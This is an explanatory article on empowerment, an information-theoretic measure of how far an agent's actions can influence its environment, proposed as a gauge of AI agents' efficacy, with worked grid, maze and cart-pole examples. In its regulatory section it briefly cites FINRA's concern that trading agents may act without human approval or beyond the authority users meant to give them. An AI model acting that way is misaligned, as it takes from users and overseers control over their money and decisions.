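# Empowerment as a measure of how far an AI agent can influence its environment

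## What does efficacy mean for an AI agent?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what later happens around it. Researchers introduced it in 2005 for simple simulated organisms. Others have since estimated it for robots, learned controllers and AI agents, which are software systems that take actions towards a goal instead of only producing text. In 2025 two AI governance researchers suggested empowerment as one way to measure an AI agent's "efficacy", which is roughly its ability to affect the world.

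Such a measure is needed because the same language model can have different powers in different products. In one, it advises a customer on which shares to sell and the customer decides, while in another it sends the order to the broker itself. Both kinds were on the market in May 2026. Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, where an agent can check a portfolio for concentration risk and then make trades to fix it. OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT financial features, but according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, these could analyse a customer's accounts and could not trade. Anthropic's Claude was among the models that Robinhood's customers could connect, and without that connection it could only give them an opinion.

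Trading is one case of a wider shift towards tools that let agents change things outside themselves. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that help with reasoning and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent. The share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of packages with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads record installations, not use, so these figures probably reflect what developers are trying out more than what agents actually do.

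Regulators have started to distinguish between advising and acting, mostly in qualitative terms. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. Less than a month after Robinhood's launch, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the US securities regulator 13 questions about such products. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. NIST, the US standards agency, gathered about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agent tools, and one proposal was to check whether a tool has permission to write as well as read. This yes-or-no test gives the same answer for an agent that can edit a calendar and an agent that can empty a bank account, so a rule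 that treats them differently needs to distinguish degrees of influence.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy (how far the agent acts without outside direction), goal complexity (how involved a goal it can pursue), generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and efficacy. They define efficacy as an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. As an example, they compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars.

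Efficacy in this sense depends on both how much control the agent has over outcomes in its environment and how much that environment matters for human life and well-being. For example, a program can have almost complete control over a game board, even though what happens on the board has very little effect on people's lives.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide control into four levels of causal impact. An agent at the "observation only" level can watch its environment but not change it. An agent with minor impact has few actions, or actions that do little, and its effects tend to be local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes to several parts of the environment, sometimes moving it into a new stable state that the environment would not have reached by itself. An agent with comprehensive impact can reshape the environment in many respects and comes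 close to controlling it fully.

For consequence, they distinguish three types of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment the agent affects the real world only through people, who read its output and decide what to do. In a physical environment the agent acts on tangible objects with no person in between, and what it does may be impossible to undo. Crossing the levels with the types gives a matrix of efficacy scores from E.0 to E.5 (the matrix has "constrained" where the list of levels has "minor"):

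| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Minor (constrained) | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

A robot that can only push boxes along one shelf has minor impact in a physical environment, so it scores E.3. A chatbot whose advice makes a lasting change to how a hospital plans its shifts also scores E.3, because it has intermediate impact in a mediated environment.

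Above the row of zeros, each score in the matrix is the sum of the points for impact (1 for minor, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and the points for environment (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated, 2 for physical). One step up in control therefore always counts as much as one step up in environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not argue for this equal weighting, and they accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. An agent that perceives everything in its environment but cannot change it scores E.0, even though the definition of efficacy includes perception. That is reasonable for a measure of causal influence, but it leaves out an agent that reads confidential files and might leak them.

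Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score four real systems. AlphaGo, which plays Go, gets E.1, ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3 and a Waymo driverless car gets E.4. The AlphaGo score shows how much room the levels leave for judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its domain but rate its impact as low because it cannot change the rules of Go. Someone who took "control over outcomes" to mean control over who wins would put AlphaGo in the comprehensive row, at E.3.

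The trading agent is hard to place on the scale, even though it is the example that motivates it. Its environment is not simulated, since the money is real and nobody can reset the market. It is not physical, since the agent doesn't act on tangible objects. It is not quite mediated either, because the order goes from the agent to the broker's software without a person having to interpret it. The nearest case among the four scored systems is Claude with tools, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as working mainly in a mediated environment with some capacity to act more directly. If the trading agent goes in the mediated column on the same reasoning, it shares that column with the adviser that only recommends. The scale then separates the two only by whether somebody judges the impact to be minor or intermediate.

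A related difficulty is that efficacy overlaps with autonomy. Robinhood's virtual credit card for agents lets the customer choose whether to approve every purchase by hand. The environment is mediated only when approvals are on, because a person then stands between the agent and the shop. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, separates an agent's "action-space", which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. It treats human approval as part of autonomy, so changing the approval setting leaves the action-space unchanged. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, the same setting can change both the efficacy and autonomy scores, and a regulator who added them together would count it twice.

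Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels only as heuristics, for use before anyone has studied a particular system closely. They write that evaluating a specific system requires a more precise understanding of how it can and cannot influence the world. They name speed, scale and reversibility as dimensions that the matrix might need, and they hope for assessment tools and benchmarks that would make ratings consistent. In a footnote, they mention empowerment as one possible measure of the control part. The "action" label covers 65% of downloads, so it does little to distinguish between tools. Stein cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's work when calling for a finer classification.

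### Agents, bits and channels

Measuring an agent's control over its environment requires a few ideas from the theory of agents and from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

An agent, in the broad textbook sense, is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. One example is a robot arm with a camera, at a table with one coin on it. The state of the environment is which face of the coin is up. The robot has two actions, turning the coin over and leaving it alone. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses between them. "Turn the coin over whenever it shows tails" is a policy, and so is "roll a die and turn the coin over on a six", which makes the choice random. What an agent does depends on its policy as well as on its environment and available actions, but what it could do depends only on the last two.

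A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Entropy extends this to any uncertain quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two fair coins together have 2 bits. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0 bits.

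Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent sets a switch up or down, and a lamp is lit or dark a moment later. Write A for the position of the switch and S for the state of the lamp. Then

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains, on average, for someone who knows the position of the switch. If the agent picks the position with a fair coin and the lamp always obeys, the lamp's entropy is 1 bit, knowing the switch removes all of it, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a loose wire makes the lamp do the opposite of what it should one time in ten, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information drops to 0.531. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the agent does, the mutual information is zero.

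Mutual information is also zero when the lamp works perfectly but the agent always leaves the switch up. The lamp is then always lit, so knowing the switch's position removes no uncertainty about it. Mutual information therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as on the wiring, and a low value can mean either that the agent has little influence over the lamp or that it rarely varies its actions.

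Mutual information alone also doesn't show whether one thing causes another. If an agent turns on its lamp whenever it sees the neighbour's light go on, its switch and that light will be strongly correlated, even though the agent has no influence on the neighbour. Describing the relationship as a causal channel solves this problem. A channel gives the probability of each output for each input, and in a causal channel these are the probabilities that hold when someone sets the input at will. For the lamp with the loose wire, setting the switch up gives light with probability 0.9, and setting it down gives light with probability 0.1. The neighbour's light is equally likely to be on whichever way the switch is set.

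Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve:

C = max I(A;S), taken over all probability distributions p(a) on the inputs

The capacity of the working lamp is 1 bit, even if the agent never touches the switch. The capacity of the lamp with the loose wire is 0.531 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing up and down equally often. Because capacity is the maximum over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, it depends on the agent's situation rather than on what the agent happens to do.

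Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) write in *Empowerment* that it should quantify how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". Influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. If an agent in a sealed room has a switch that works a lamp in the street, but can never sense the change, its empowerment on this account is zero.

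### Range, reliability, consequence and persistence

A measure of efficacy would first have to capture the range of effects that an agent can bring about. Counting the agent's tools or buttons can overstate that range, since four buttons that all switch on the same lamp offer no more choice of outcome than one. It can also understate the range, because one tool may have many uses. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, whereas a tool for operating a web browser can fetch a file that the user needs or a piece of malware. An agent with only a browser can probably do more than an agent with forty ways to query one database. Channel capacity avoids both errors in principle, since it depends on how many outcomes an observer could tell apart among those the agent can produce.

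A wide range of possible outcomes gives an agent little control if it can't reliably choose among them. Consider a dial with eight positions that sets a lamp to eight levels of brightness. If the dial works, its capacity is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Now suppose a fault makes positions one and two each give the first or second brightness at random, and affects the other three neighbouring pairs in the same way. The lamp can still show all eight levels, but the agent can only choose among four pairs of levels, so the capacity falls to 2 bits. A trading agent that misreads half its instructions has lost control in much the same way, though it may well be able to do more harm.

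Empowerment does not measure how much is at stake in an agent's choices. The choice between buying and not buying carries at most one bit, whether the order is for one share or a million. Robinhood's agents can reach only the money that the customer has put in a dedicated account, which greatly limits the possible loss. But an agent with the same tools and the same permitted orders could run an account holding a hundred dollars or a hundred thousand. A measure based only on how many outcomes the agent can choose between would miss this difference, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to capture with their types of environment.

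An agent's influence also depends on when it is measured, because some effects don't last. A spring-loaded switch that lights a lamp for one second gives the agent a full bit of influence over the lamp half a second later and none a minute later. Effects also differ in whether anyone can undo them. If an agent moves a meeting to Thursday, someone can quickly move it back, but nobody can take back an email it has sent to a client. IMDA uses similar examples to explain why a risk assessment should include reversibility. It also describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, graded the requests its own IT support agent would handle by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Password resets went into the lowest tier, where the agent works without an engineer. Changes to security settings and releases of new software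 to live systems went into the highest, although any of these jobs may take the agent only a few commands.

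## How is empowerment defined?

Empowerment came out of research on simulated organisms and robots. Designers often steer such agents with a utility function, which scores how desirable each situation is, but they usually have to write a new one for every task and body. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single function that would suit any agent. They also thought that natural selection, which gives feedback mainly through deaths, provides too little feedback to shape an animal's behaviour in every situation it might meet. Animals might therefore also rely on some general-purpose sense of which situations are good to be in.

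Familiar goals inspired the idea of empowerment. In the board game Othello, players do better, other things being equal, when they have more legal moves. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In each case the better position offers more options, which led to the rule "keep your options open".

Options are better measured by their results than by the number of available actions, since several buttons may work the same lamp. In a companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), the same three researchers point out that it can also be unclear when two results count as different. Whether someone turns a page with the left hand or the right, the result is the same if only the visible page matters, but not if the feeling of the moving hand matters too. The researchers therefore count only differences that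 reach the agent's own sensors.

### The formula

For an agent that takes n actions and then reads its sensor, empowerment is

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), taken over all probability distributions p(aⁿ)

Here t is the current time step and n is the horizon. Aⁿ is the whole sequence of n actions, which the formula treats as one input, so an agent with two actions and a horizon of three has eight possible inputs. Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the last action, and p(aⁿ) is the probability of choosing each sequence. The channel p(sₜ₊ₙ|aⁿ) describes how the environment responds, by giving the probability of each reading after each sequence. This channel usually depends on where the agent starts, so the same agent can have more empowerment in one place than in another. When outcomes are noisy, a standard algorithm finds the maximum.

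Taking the maximum makes the result independent of how the agent actually chooses its actions. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses "effective empowerment" for the mutual information under the policy an agent actually follows. Empowerment itself does not depend on that policy, so the distribution p(aⁿ) that achieves the maximum does not predict the agent's behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this distribution as a device for scoring a state. Measuring potential makes sense for AI agents because a new prompt can change an agent's policy while its tools stay the same.

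The 2005 formula is "open-loop", meaning the agent fixes all n actions in advance and cannot react to what happens in between. This can lower its empowerment. Suppose the robot with the coin takes one action, somebody then tosses the coin, and the robot takes a second action. If the robot fixed both actions beforehand, the final face is random whatever it does, and its empowerment is zero. If it can look at the coin after the toss, it can determine which face ends up showing, and its empowerment is 1 bit.

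*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) builds on a closed-loop version of empowerment that Philippe Capdepuy proposed in 2011. This version lets the agent react to what it observes, and it replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only the influence of earlier actions on later observations. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. That seems doubtful for AI agents, which commonly read the result of one tool call before making the next. The open-loop formula could understate what these agents can do.

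The channel used to calculate empowerment can be based on the environment's true probabilities or on the agent's beliefs about them. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the first result "objective empowerment" and the second "subjective empowerment". If an agent's password also opens the payroll system but the agent has no record of this, its objective empowerment is higher than its subjective empowerment. The objective value is probably more useful for judging risk, since the agent might find out about the access.

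### A grid, a box and a maze

The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result. Someone who knows the sequence then has no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). Entropy is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. If there are N distinguishable outcomes, therefore,

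E = log₂ N

Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent on an endless square grid. At each step the agent moves one cell left, right, forward or back, or stays where it is, and its sensor reports its exact position. Because it can stay put, it can finish n steps in any cell that is at most n moves away. There are 4 cells exactly one move away, 8 cells exactly two moves away, and in general 4k cells exactly k moves away. With the starting cell, the total is

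1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. It can reach 13 cells in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 cells in five steps (log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits). There are 5⁵ = 3,125 five-step sequences, but nearly all of them end in a cell that other sequences also reach. To achieve the maximum, the agent has to make the 61 cells equally likely, which is different from choosing all 3,125 sequences with equal probability.

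The researchers then put a box on the grid and calculated the five-step empowerment of every cell around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position.

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks the agent's path. An agent next to the box can reach only 58 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 58, or about 5.86 bits. The box occupies one cell, and walking round it takes two extra moves, which puts the two furthest cells directly behind it out of reach. Sensing the box makes no difference here, because the box never moves.

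A pushable box raises an agent's empowerment in nearby cells if the agent can sense the box. An outcome is then a pair of positions, one for the agent and one for the box, so two routes to the same cell lead to different outcomes if they leave the box in different places. The highest value, 7.79 bits, corresponds to roughly 220 distinguishable pairs.

If the agent can push the box but not sense it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as if there were no box. The agent can still push the box to all the same places as before, and an outside observer would see it move. An evaluator who cared about the box would have to include it in the outcome variable, whether or not the agent could sense it.

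The paper's last experiment used a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Over five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most enclosed cell, from which an agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best-placed cell, from which it could reach 46. The experiment also compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with the average length of the shortest paths from that cell to all the others. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average paths. This was promising because the average path length depends on the whole maze, while empowerment depends only on what lies within the horizon. But the test was fairly weak, because an agent in the best cell could reach 85 of the 100 cells in ten steps.

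Empowerment would also stop matching path lengths if the maze contained a predator. Once the predator has eaten the agent, no action makes any difference, so empowerment is zero, but the path lengths stay the same.

Salge and colleagues report that later work by Tom Anthony and colleagues found similar correlations in box-pushing worlds and random networks, but that the correlation fails when the box is beyond the agent's horizon. They left open how far the relationship holds in general. Ji and colleagues have since proved part of an answer for a closed-loop version of empowerment. They consider all the probability distributions over later states that an agent could bring about from its current state, and choose the reference distribution whose distance to the furthest of these is smallest. They prove that this distance equals the agent's empowerment. Distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence,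 which measures how easily observations can tell one distribution from another.

A highly empowered state is central in the sense that an agent can reach very different futures from it, but it need not be in the physical middle of the space. In one grid world, an agent needed a key to enter part of the space. An agent that moved towards higher empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the room.

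### How high and how low can it go?

Mutual information is the same in either direction:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

None of these entropies can be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the outcomes or the entropy of the action sequences. Each of those is at most the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With |A| actions available at each step and |S| possible outcomes,

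0 ≤ E ≤ min(n log₂ |A|, log₂ |S|)

On the open grid, the actions limit empowerment to 5 log₂ 5, or 11.6 bits, but the 61 reachable cells limit it further, to log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. In the closed-loop version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, the outcome is the whole path through the states, and the limit from the actions is still the number of steps times log₂ |A|.

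These limits are easy to calculate for an AI agent. If the agent makes three calls, each to one of 40 tools with no further settings, its actions limit empowerment to 3 log₂ 40, or about 16 bits. If the evaluator records only whether the task succeeded, there are two outcomes, which limit empowerment to 1 bit. Doubling the number of tools would then raise the limit from the actions by 3 bits, but empowerment still couldn't exceed 1 bit.

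Empowerment is zero exactly when every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of outcomes. Abel and colleagues point out that in some environments this is true for every possible agent, however capable. They also prove a limit involving plasticity, their term for how much an agent's observations influence its actions. When effective empowerment and plasticity are measured over the same period, their sum cannot exceed a ceiling set by the numbers of possible actions and observations. An agent whose plasticity is at the ceiling therefore has no effective empowerment over that period. Plasticity might be one way to measure the perception part of efficacy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix leaves out.

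### Evolved sensors, a pole and a robot dog

If empowerment is a good general-purpose goal, agents that maximise it should develop sensible bodies and behaviour. The companion paper tested the prediction about bodies. Its agent lived on a grid with a source at the centre, whose signal weakened with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around it and reported which point had the strongest. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged the points over many generations and kept the layouts that scored highest, where the score was four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each point.

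For an agent at the source, or ten cells east of it, the best sensors gave 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, the maximum for a sensor with 20 readings. For an agent 20 cells east and 20 cells north or south, the best sensor gave only 2.807 bits. Near the source, the best layout was a cluster of points whose reading gave the agent's approximate position relative to the source. Far from the source, the reading gave only the agent's direction from it. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues moved the starting position one cell at a time and found that the best layout switched from a cluster to an arc at a distance of about 12 cells.

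In the companion paper, the researchers also evolved the agent's actions for a fixed sensor with 16 readings. Near the source, four actions were enough to reach the limit of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Repeated runs produced many different sets of actions with the same score, whereas the sensors evolved for agents far from the source were almost identical each time. Their explanation is that an agent can make up for an awkward set of moves by choosing different sequences, but a sensor can pick up only the information the environment provides. Similarly, two AI agents with quite different tools could easily have equal empowerment.

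The 2008 paper tested behaviour on a standard problem from control engineering, a cart with a pole hinged on top. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and the outcome variable was the angle of the pole after ten pushes. At each step the controller chose the push that led to the state with the highest ten-step empowerment. It kept the pole upright without being given that goal. Many final angles can be reached from the upright position, but a pole that has tilted too far will fall whatever the cart does, so empowerment there is zero.

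This worked partly because the usual goal happens to be a state with many options. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that maximising empowerment would be the wrong strategy if somebody wanted the pole to fall to the right. Their controller also needed a model of the cart to calculate what each sequence of pushes would do.

The same paper extended the definition to agents that know something about their situation. Suppose someone reverses the wiring of a lamp on half of all days, chosen at random. An agent that knows which kind of day it is has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, while an agent that doesn't know has zero, because moving the switch up is equally likely to turn the lamp on or off. "Contextual empowerment" is the average of the empowerment values in each known situation, and it is never lower than the value for an agent that ignores the situation.

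The researchers tried this on a Sony robot dog that tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. For part of the time, they placed a book in front of the robot, which changed how tilting affected the reading. They then evolved a two-state memory to increase the robot's contextual empowerment. Where the book made a significant difference to empowerment, the memory's state tended to match whether the book was there, even though the algorithm had used only the robot's own actions and readings. The setup was very simple, with one kind of action and a two-second wait after each, so the experiment shows only that the idea can work on a physical machine.

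### Controllability and observability

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft, already had two concepts that resemble parts of empowerment. A system is controllable if some input can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone can work out its state from its outputs. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) defined versions of both in terms of entropy, and the companion paper of 2005 drew on it.

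Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as essentially a combined measure of controllability and observability, since the agent has to influence the world and also sense the result. The box that the agent could push but not sense was controllable but not observable, so it added nothing to the agent's empowerment.

The main difference is that tests in control theory usually count dimensions, such as the independent directions the inputs can move a system in, while empowerment also depends on how strong the inputs are compared with the noise. For example, suppose a motor positions a slider that is also subject to random vibration. If the motor can produce movements with variance P, and the vibration is Gaussian with variance N, a standard result gives a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + P/N). A motor with P three times N has 1 bit of empowerment, and one with P fifteen times N has 2 bits. The slider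 is controllable in the control-theory sense with either motor.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, worked out the connection for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Their method uses the controllability Gramian, a matrix engineers use to find how strongly inputs over a period can push a system in each direction. They had to limit the total power of the control signal because otherwise the capacity would be infinite. In their simulations, the capacity stopped growing at longer time horizons because the effects of the earliest inputs had died away by the time of the measurement.

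## What must be fixed before empowerment has a value?

The robot with the coin had no empowerment when it fixed both its actions in advance, and 1 bit when it could look at the coin in between, although the robot, the coin and the toss were the same. An empowerment value therefore depends on modelling choices as well as on the agent and its environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits some of these choices when it describes empowerment as a property of a state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions. The general definition by Abel and colleagues, set out in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), also requires specifying which policies the agent could follow, the period in which its actions count, and the period in which its observations count.

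### Outcomes and how finely to record them

Klyubin and colleagues counted only what the agent's own sensors could detect, which suits a measure that an organism might use to guide itself. Someone assessing an AI agent from outside may also care about effects the agent never observes, such as moving the box it could push but not sense. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines effective empowerment over the environment's underlying states to capture the agent's true influence.

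Empowerment over the state and empowerment over the observation can have quite different values. Suppose an agent can set a room to any of eight temperatures, but its thermometer reads only "warm" or "cold", with four temperatures in each group. The agent has 3 bits of empowerment over the temperature and 1 bit over the reading. Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that empowerment over the state can exceed empowerment over the observation by at most the largest uncertainty about the state that can remain once the observation is known. Here, each reading leaves four possible temperatures, so the limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which equals the difference in this example.

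The choice of what the agent observes can also raise its empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses both its position and every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so five steps on the open grid give 11.6 bits instead of 5.93, even if the agent is walled in. This could easily happen with language-model agents, since their input usually includes a transcript of their past actions. If an assessor used the whole input as the outcome variable, an agent whose every tool call failed could still reach the maximum, because the transcript would record which calls it made.

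Recording outcomes in more detail never lowers empowerment, but raises it only if the agent can control the extra detail. In one experiment in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), an agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could change which digits they were. The environment then picked a random picture of each digit. There were 60,000² possible pairs of pictures but only 100 pairs of digits. The trained agent's estimated empowerment was 6.64 bits, which corresponds to 99.5 distinguishable states, so the variation in handwriting, which the agent could not control, did not raise it.

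The resolution mattered more for the pole on the cart. Klyubin and colleagues divided the pole's angle into 101 equal bins, which limited empowerment to log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. They also started each calculation from a cluster of 625 slightly different states. Without the bins and the cluster, nearly all of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes could have ended at slightly different angles, and even a pole that was certain to fall could have scored close to 10 bits until it landed. In the robot-dog experiment, the increase in empowerment from knowing about the book also depended on how finely the researchers divided the head movements and the distance readings. Someone assessing AI agents would have to decide, for example, whether two emails that differ by a comma are different outcomes.

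### Actions and the skill to use them

Text makes the set of actions just as hard to define. Choosing one of 40 tools carries at most 5.3 bits. But if one tool sends a 100-character message written with 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 475 bits. An assessor who treats the wording as part of both the action and the outcome would give this tool far more weight than all the others combined. An assessor who records only whether the agent sent a message would give it at most 1 bit.

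We must also decide whether to count actions the agent doesn't know how to use. Klyubin and colleagues leave out the controller and count everything the body permits. On that view, two language models with access to the same command line have the same empowerment, even if one can't write a working program. Gregor and colleagues count only the options an agent has learned to use, because an option it can't learn to use doesn't help it. The first approach measures what a set of permissions allows, which seems safer if a developer may later put a better model behind the same tools. The second is closer to what the present system can do.

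### Horizon and starting state

A very short horizon misses most of the environment. In one step, an agent at the centre of a closed room three cells wide can reach five cells, the same number as in an open field. A very long horizon can make empowerment useless for comparing positions. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and point out that an agent with 100 steps could get from any cell of the 10-by-10 maze to any other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere.

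An assessor must also choose whether to measure influence over the final outcome or the whole path to it. On the open grid, an agent can finish two steps in 13 different cells, which gives 3.70 bits. But it can take 25 different paths, so recording the position after each step gives log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. Over five steps, the final cell gives 5.93 bits and the whole path gives 11.6. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses the whole path and reports the total for the period instead of an average per step. Two published values are therefore hard to compare unless both sources state the period and what was recorded.

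Abel and colleagues let the period for actions differ from the period for observations. Someone could then measure how much an agent's actions on Monday influence what it observes on Friday, which would help to show whether effects last. Song and colleagues pick a future moment at random, with nearer moments more likely, instead of using a single horizon.

Empowerment can mean the value for one starting state or the average over many. Ignoring the state can reduce the value to zero, as in the example of the lamp with reversed wiring. Salge and colleagues add that partial knowledge of the state never gives a higher average than full knowledge.

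Even a correct average can hide a dangerous state. If ten states are equally common, an agent with 10 bits of empowerment in one state and none in the others has the same average as an agent with 1 bit in every state. The average also depends on how often each state occurs. Song and colleagues average over the states that an agent meets under its own policy, so an agent that reaches states where it has more influence can score higher than another with the same tools.

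### Reacting along the way

The open-loop form uses mutual information, which is unsuitable once the agent can react, because observations then influence actions as well. When the agent copied its neighbour's light, its switch shared information with the light, but all of that information flowed from the light to the switch.

Directed information separates the two flows. The closed-loop form in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* is

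E = max Σₜ I(A₁,…,Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁), taken over all policies that can use past observations

Here Aₜ is the action just before observation Sₜ, and the sum runs over the steps up to the horizon. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the new observation, beyond what earlier observations gave. Every term is zero for the agent that copies its neighbour.

This value is never lower than the open-loop one. The maximum includes policies that ignore every observation, and for these, directed information equals mutual information. The whole path also includes the final state, so it carries at least as much information about the actions as the final state alone.

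Gregor and colleagues tested how much the ability to react matters by training agents on grids where random pushes knocked them off course. In a four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, an agent that could react reached the equivalent of 45.9 distinguishable states (5.5 bits), while one that couldn't reached 4.7 (2.2 bits). Some of that gap may come from differences in how well the two agents learned.

A second experiment used exact calculations for the open-loop case. A narrow corridor led to a square with cells coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right were safe, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sent the agent to a corner where it was likely to be stuck for a long time. Moves sometimes failed at random, so an agent acting without observations soon lost track of which colour it was on. Open-loop empowerment in the square was low and fell as the sequences got longer,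 so an agent maximising it would have stayed in the corridor. An agent that could react to what it observed learned to move around the square safely. Open-loop empowerment was therefore wrong about the ranking of the places as well as their values. This counts against Salge and colleagues' expectation that feedback would usually make little difference.

### Beliefs and preferences

Subjective empowerment, as *Active Inference* defines it, differs from objective empowerment when the agent's beliefs about its environment are wrong. It was too low for the agent that didn't know its password opened the payroll system, and it is too high for an agent that thinks a cancelled password still works. Klyubin and colleagues had used the two terms differently in 2008. They called empowerment "objective" when the calculation used the full state of the world, and "subjective" when it used only the agent's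 own history of observations.

*Active Inference* also separates potential from actual empowerment. Potential empowerment assumes that the agent is free to choose any action, as in the original definition. Actual empowerment is what remains once the agent's preferences have narrowed the choice. A footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the player wants to score, which leaves only one option, so actual empowerment is much smaller. Ideally, a measure would show what an agent can do given both its mistakes and its preferences, but *Active Inference* offers no way to calculate that.

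### A maze with a cue

The same paper works through a simplified version of a standard test called the T-maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the cue shows which. An agent that enters the left or right arm cannot leave, so it gets the same observation forever. The four possible observations are cheese, shock, a cue pointing left and a cue pointing right.

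The paper calculates subjective potential empowerment over one step, for an agent with accurate beliefs. At the start, going left and going right each give cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as one action. Going to the cue gives different observations, so the agent has two distinguishable choices and log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. In a trap, every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0. After the agent has seen the cue, its three actions lead to three different, known observations, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. *Active Inference* uses this increase to support a general claim that exploring raises empowerment.

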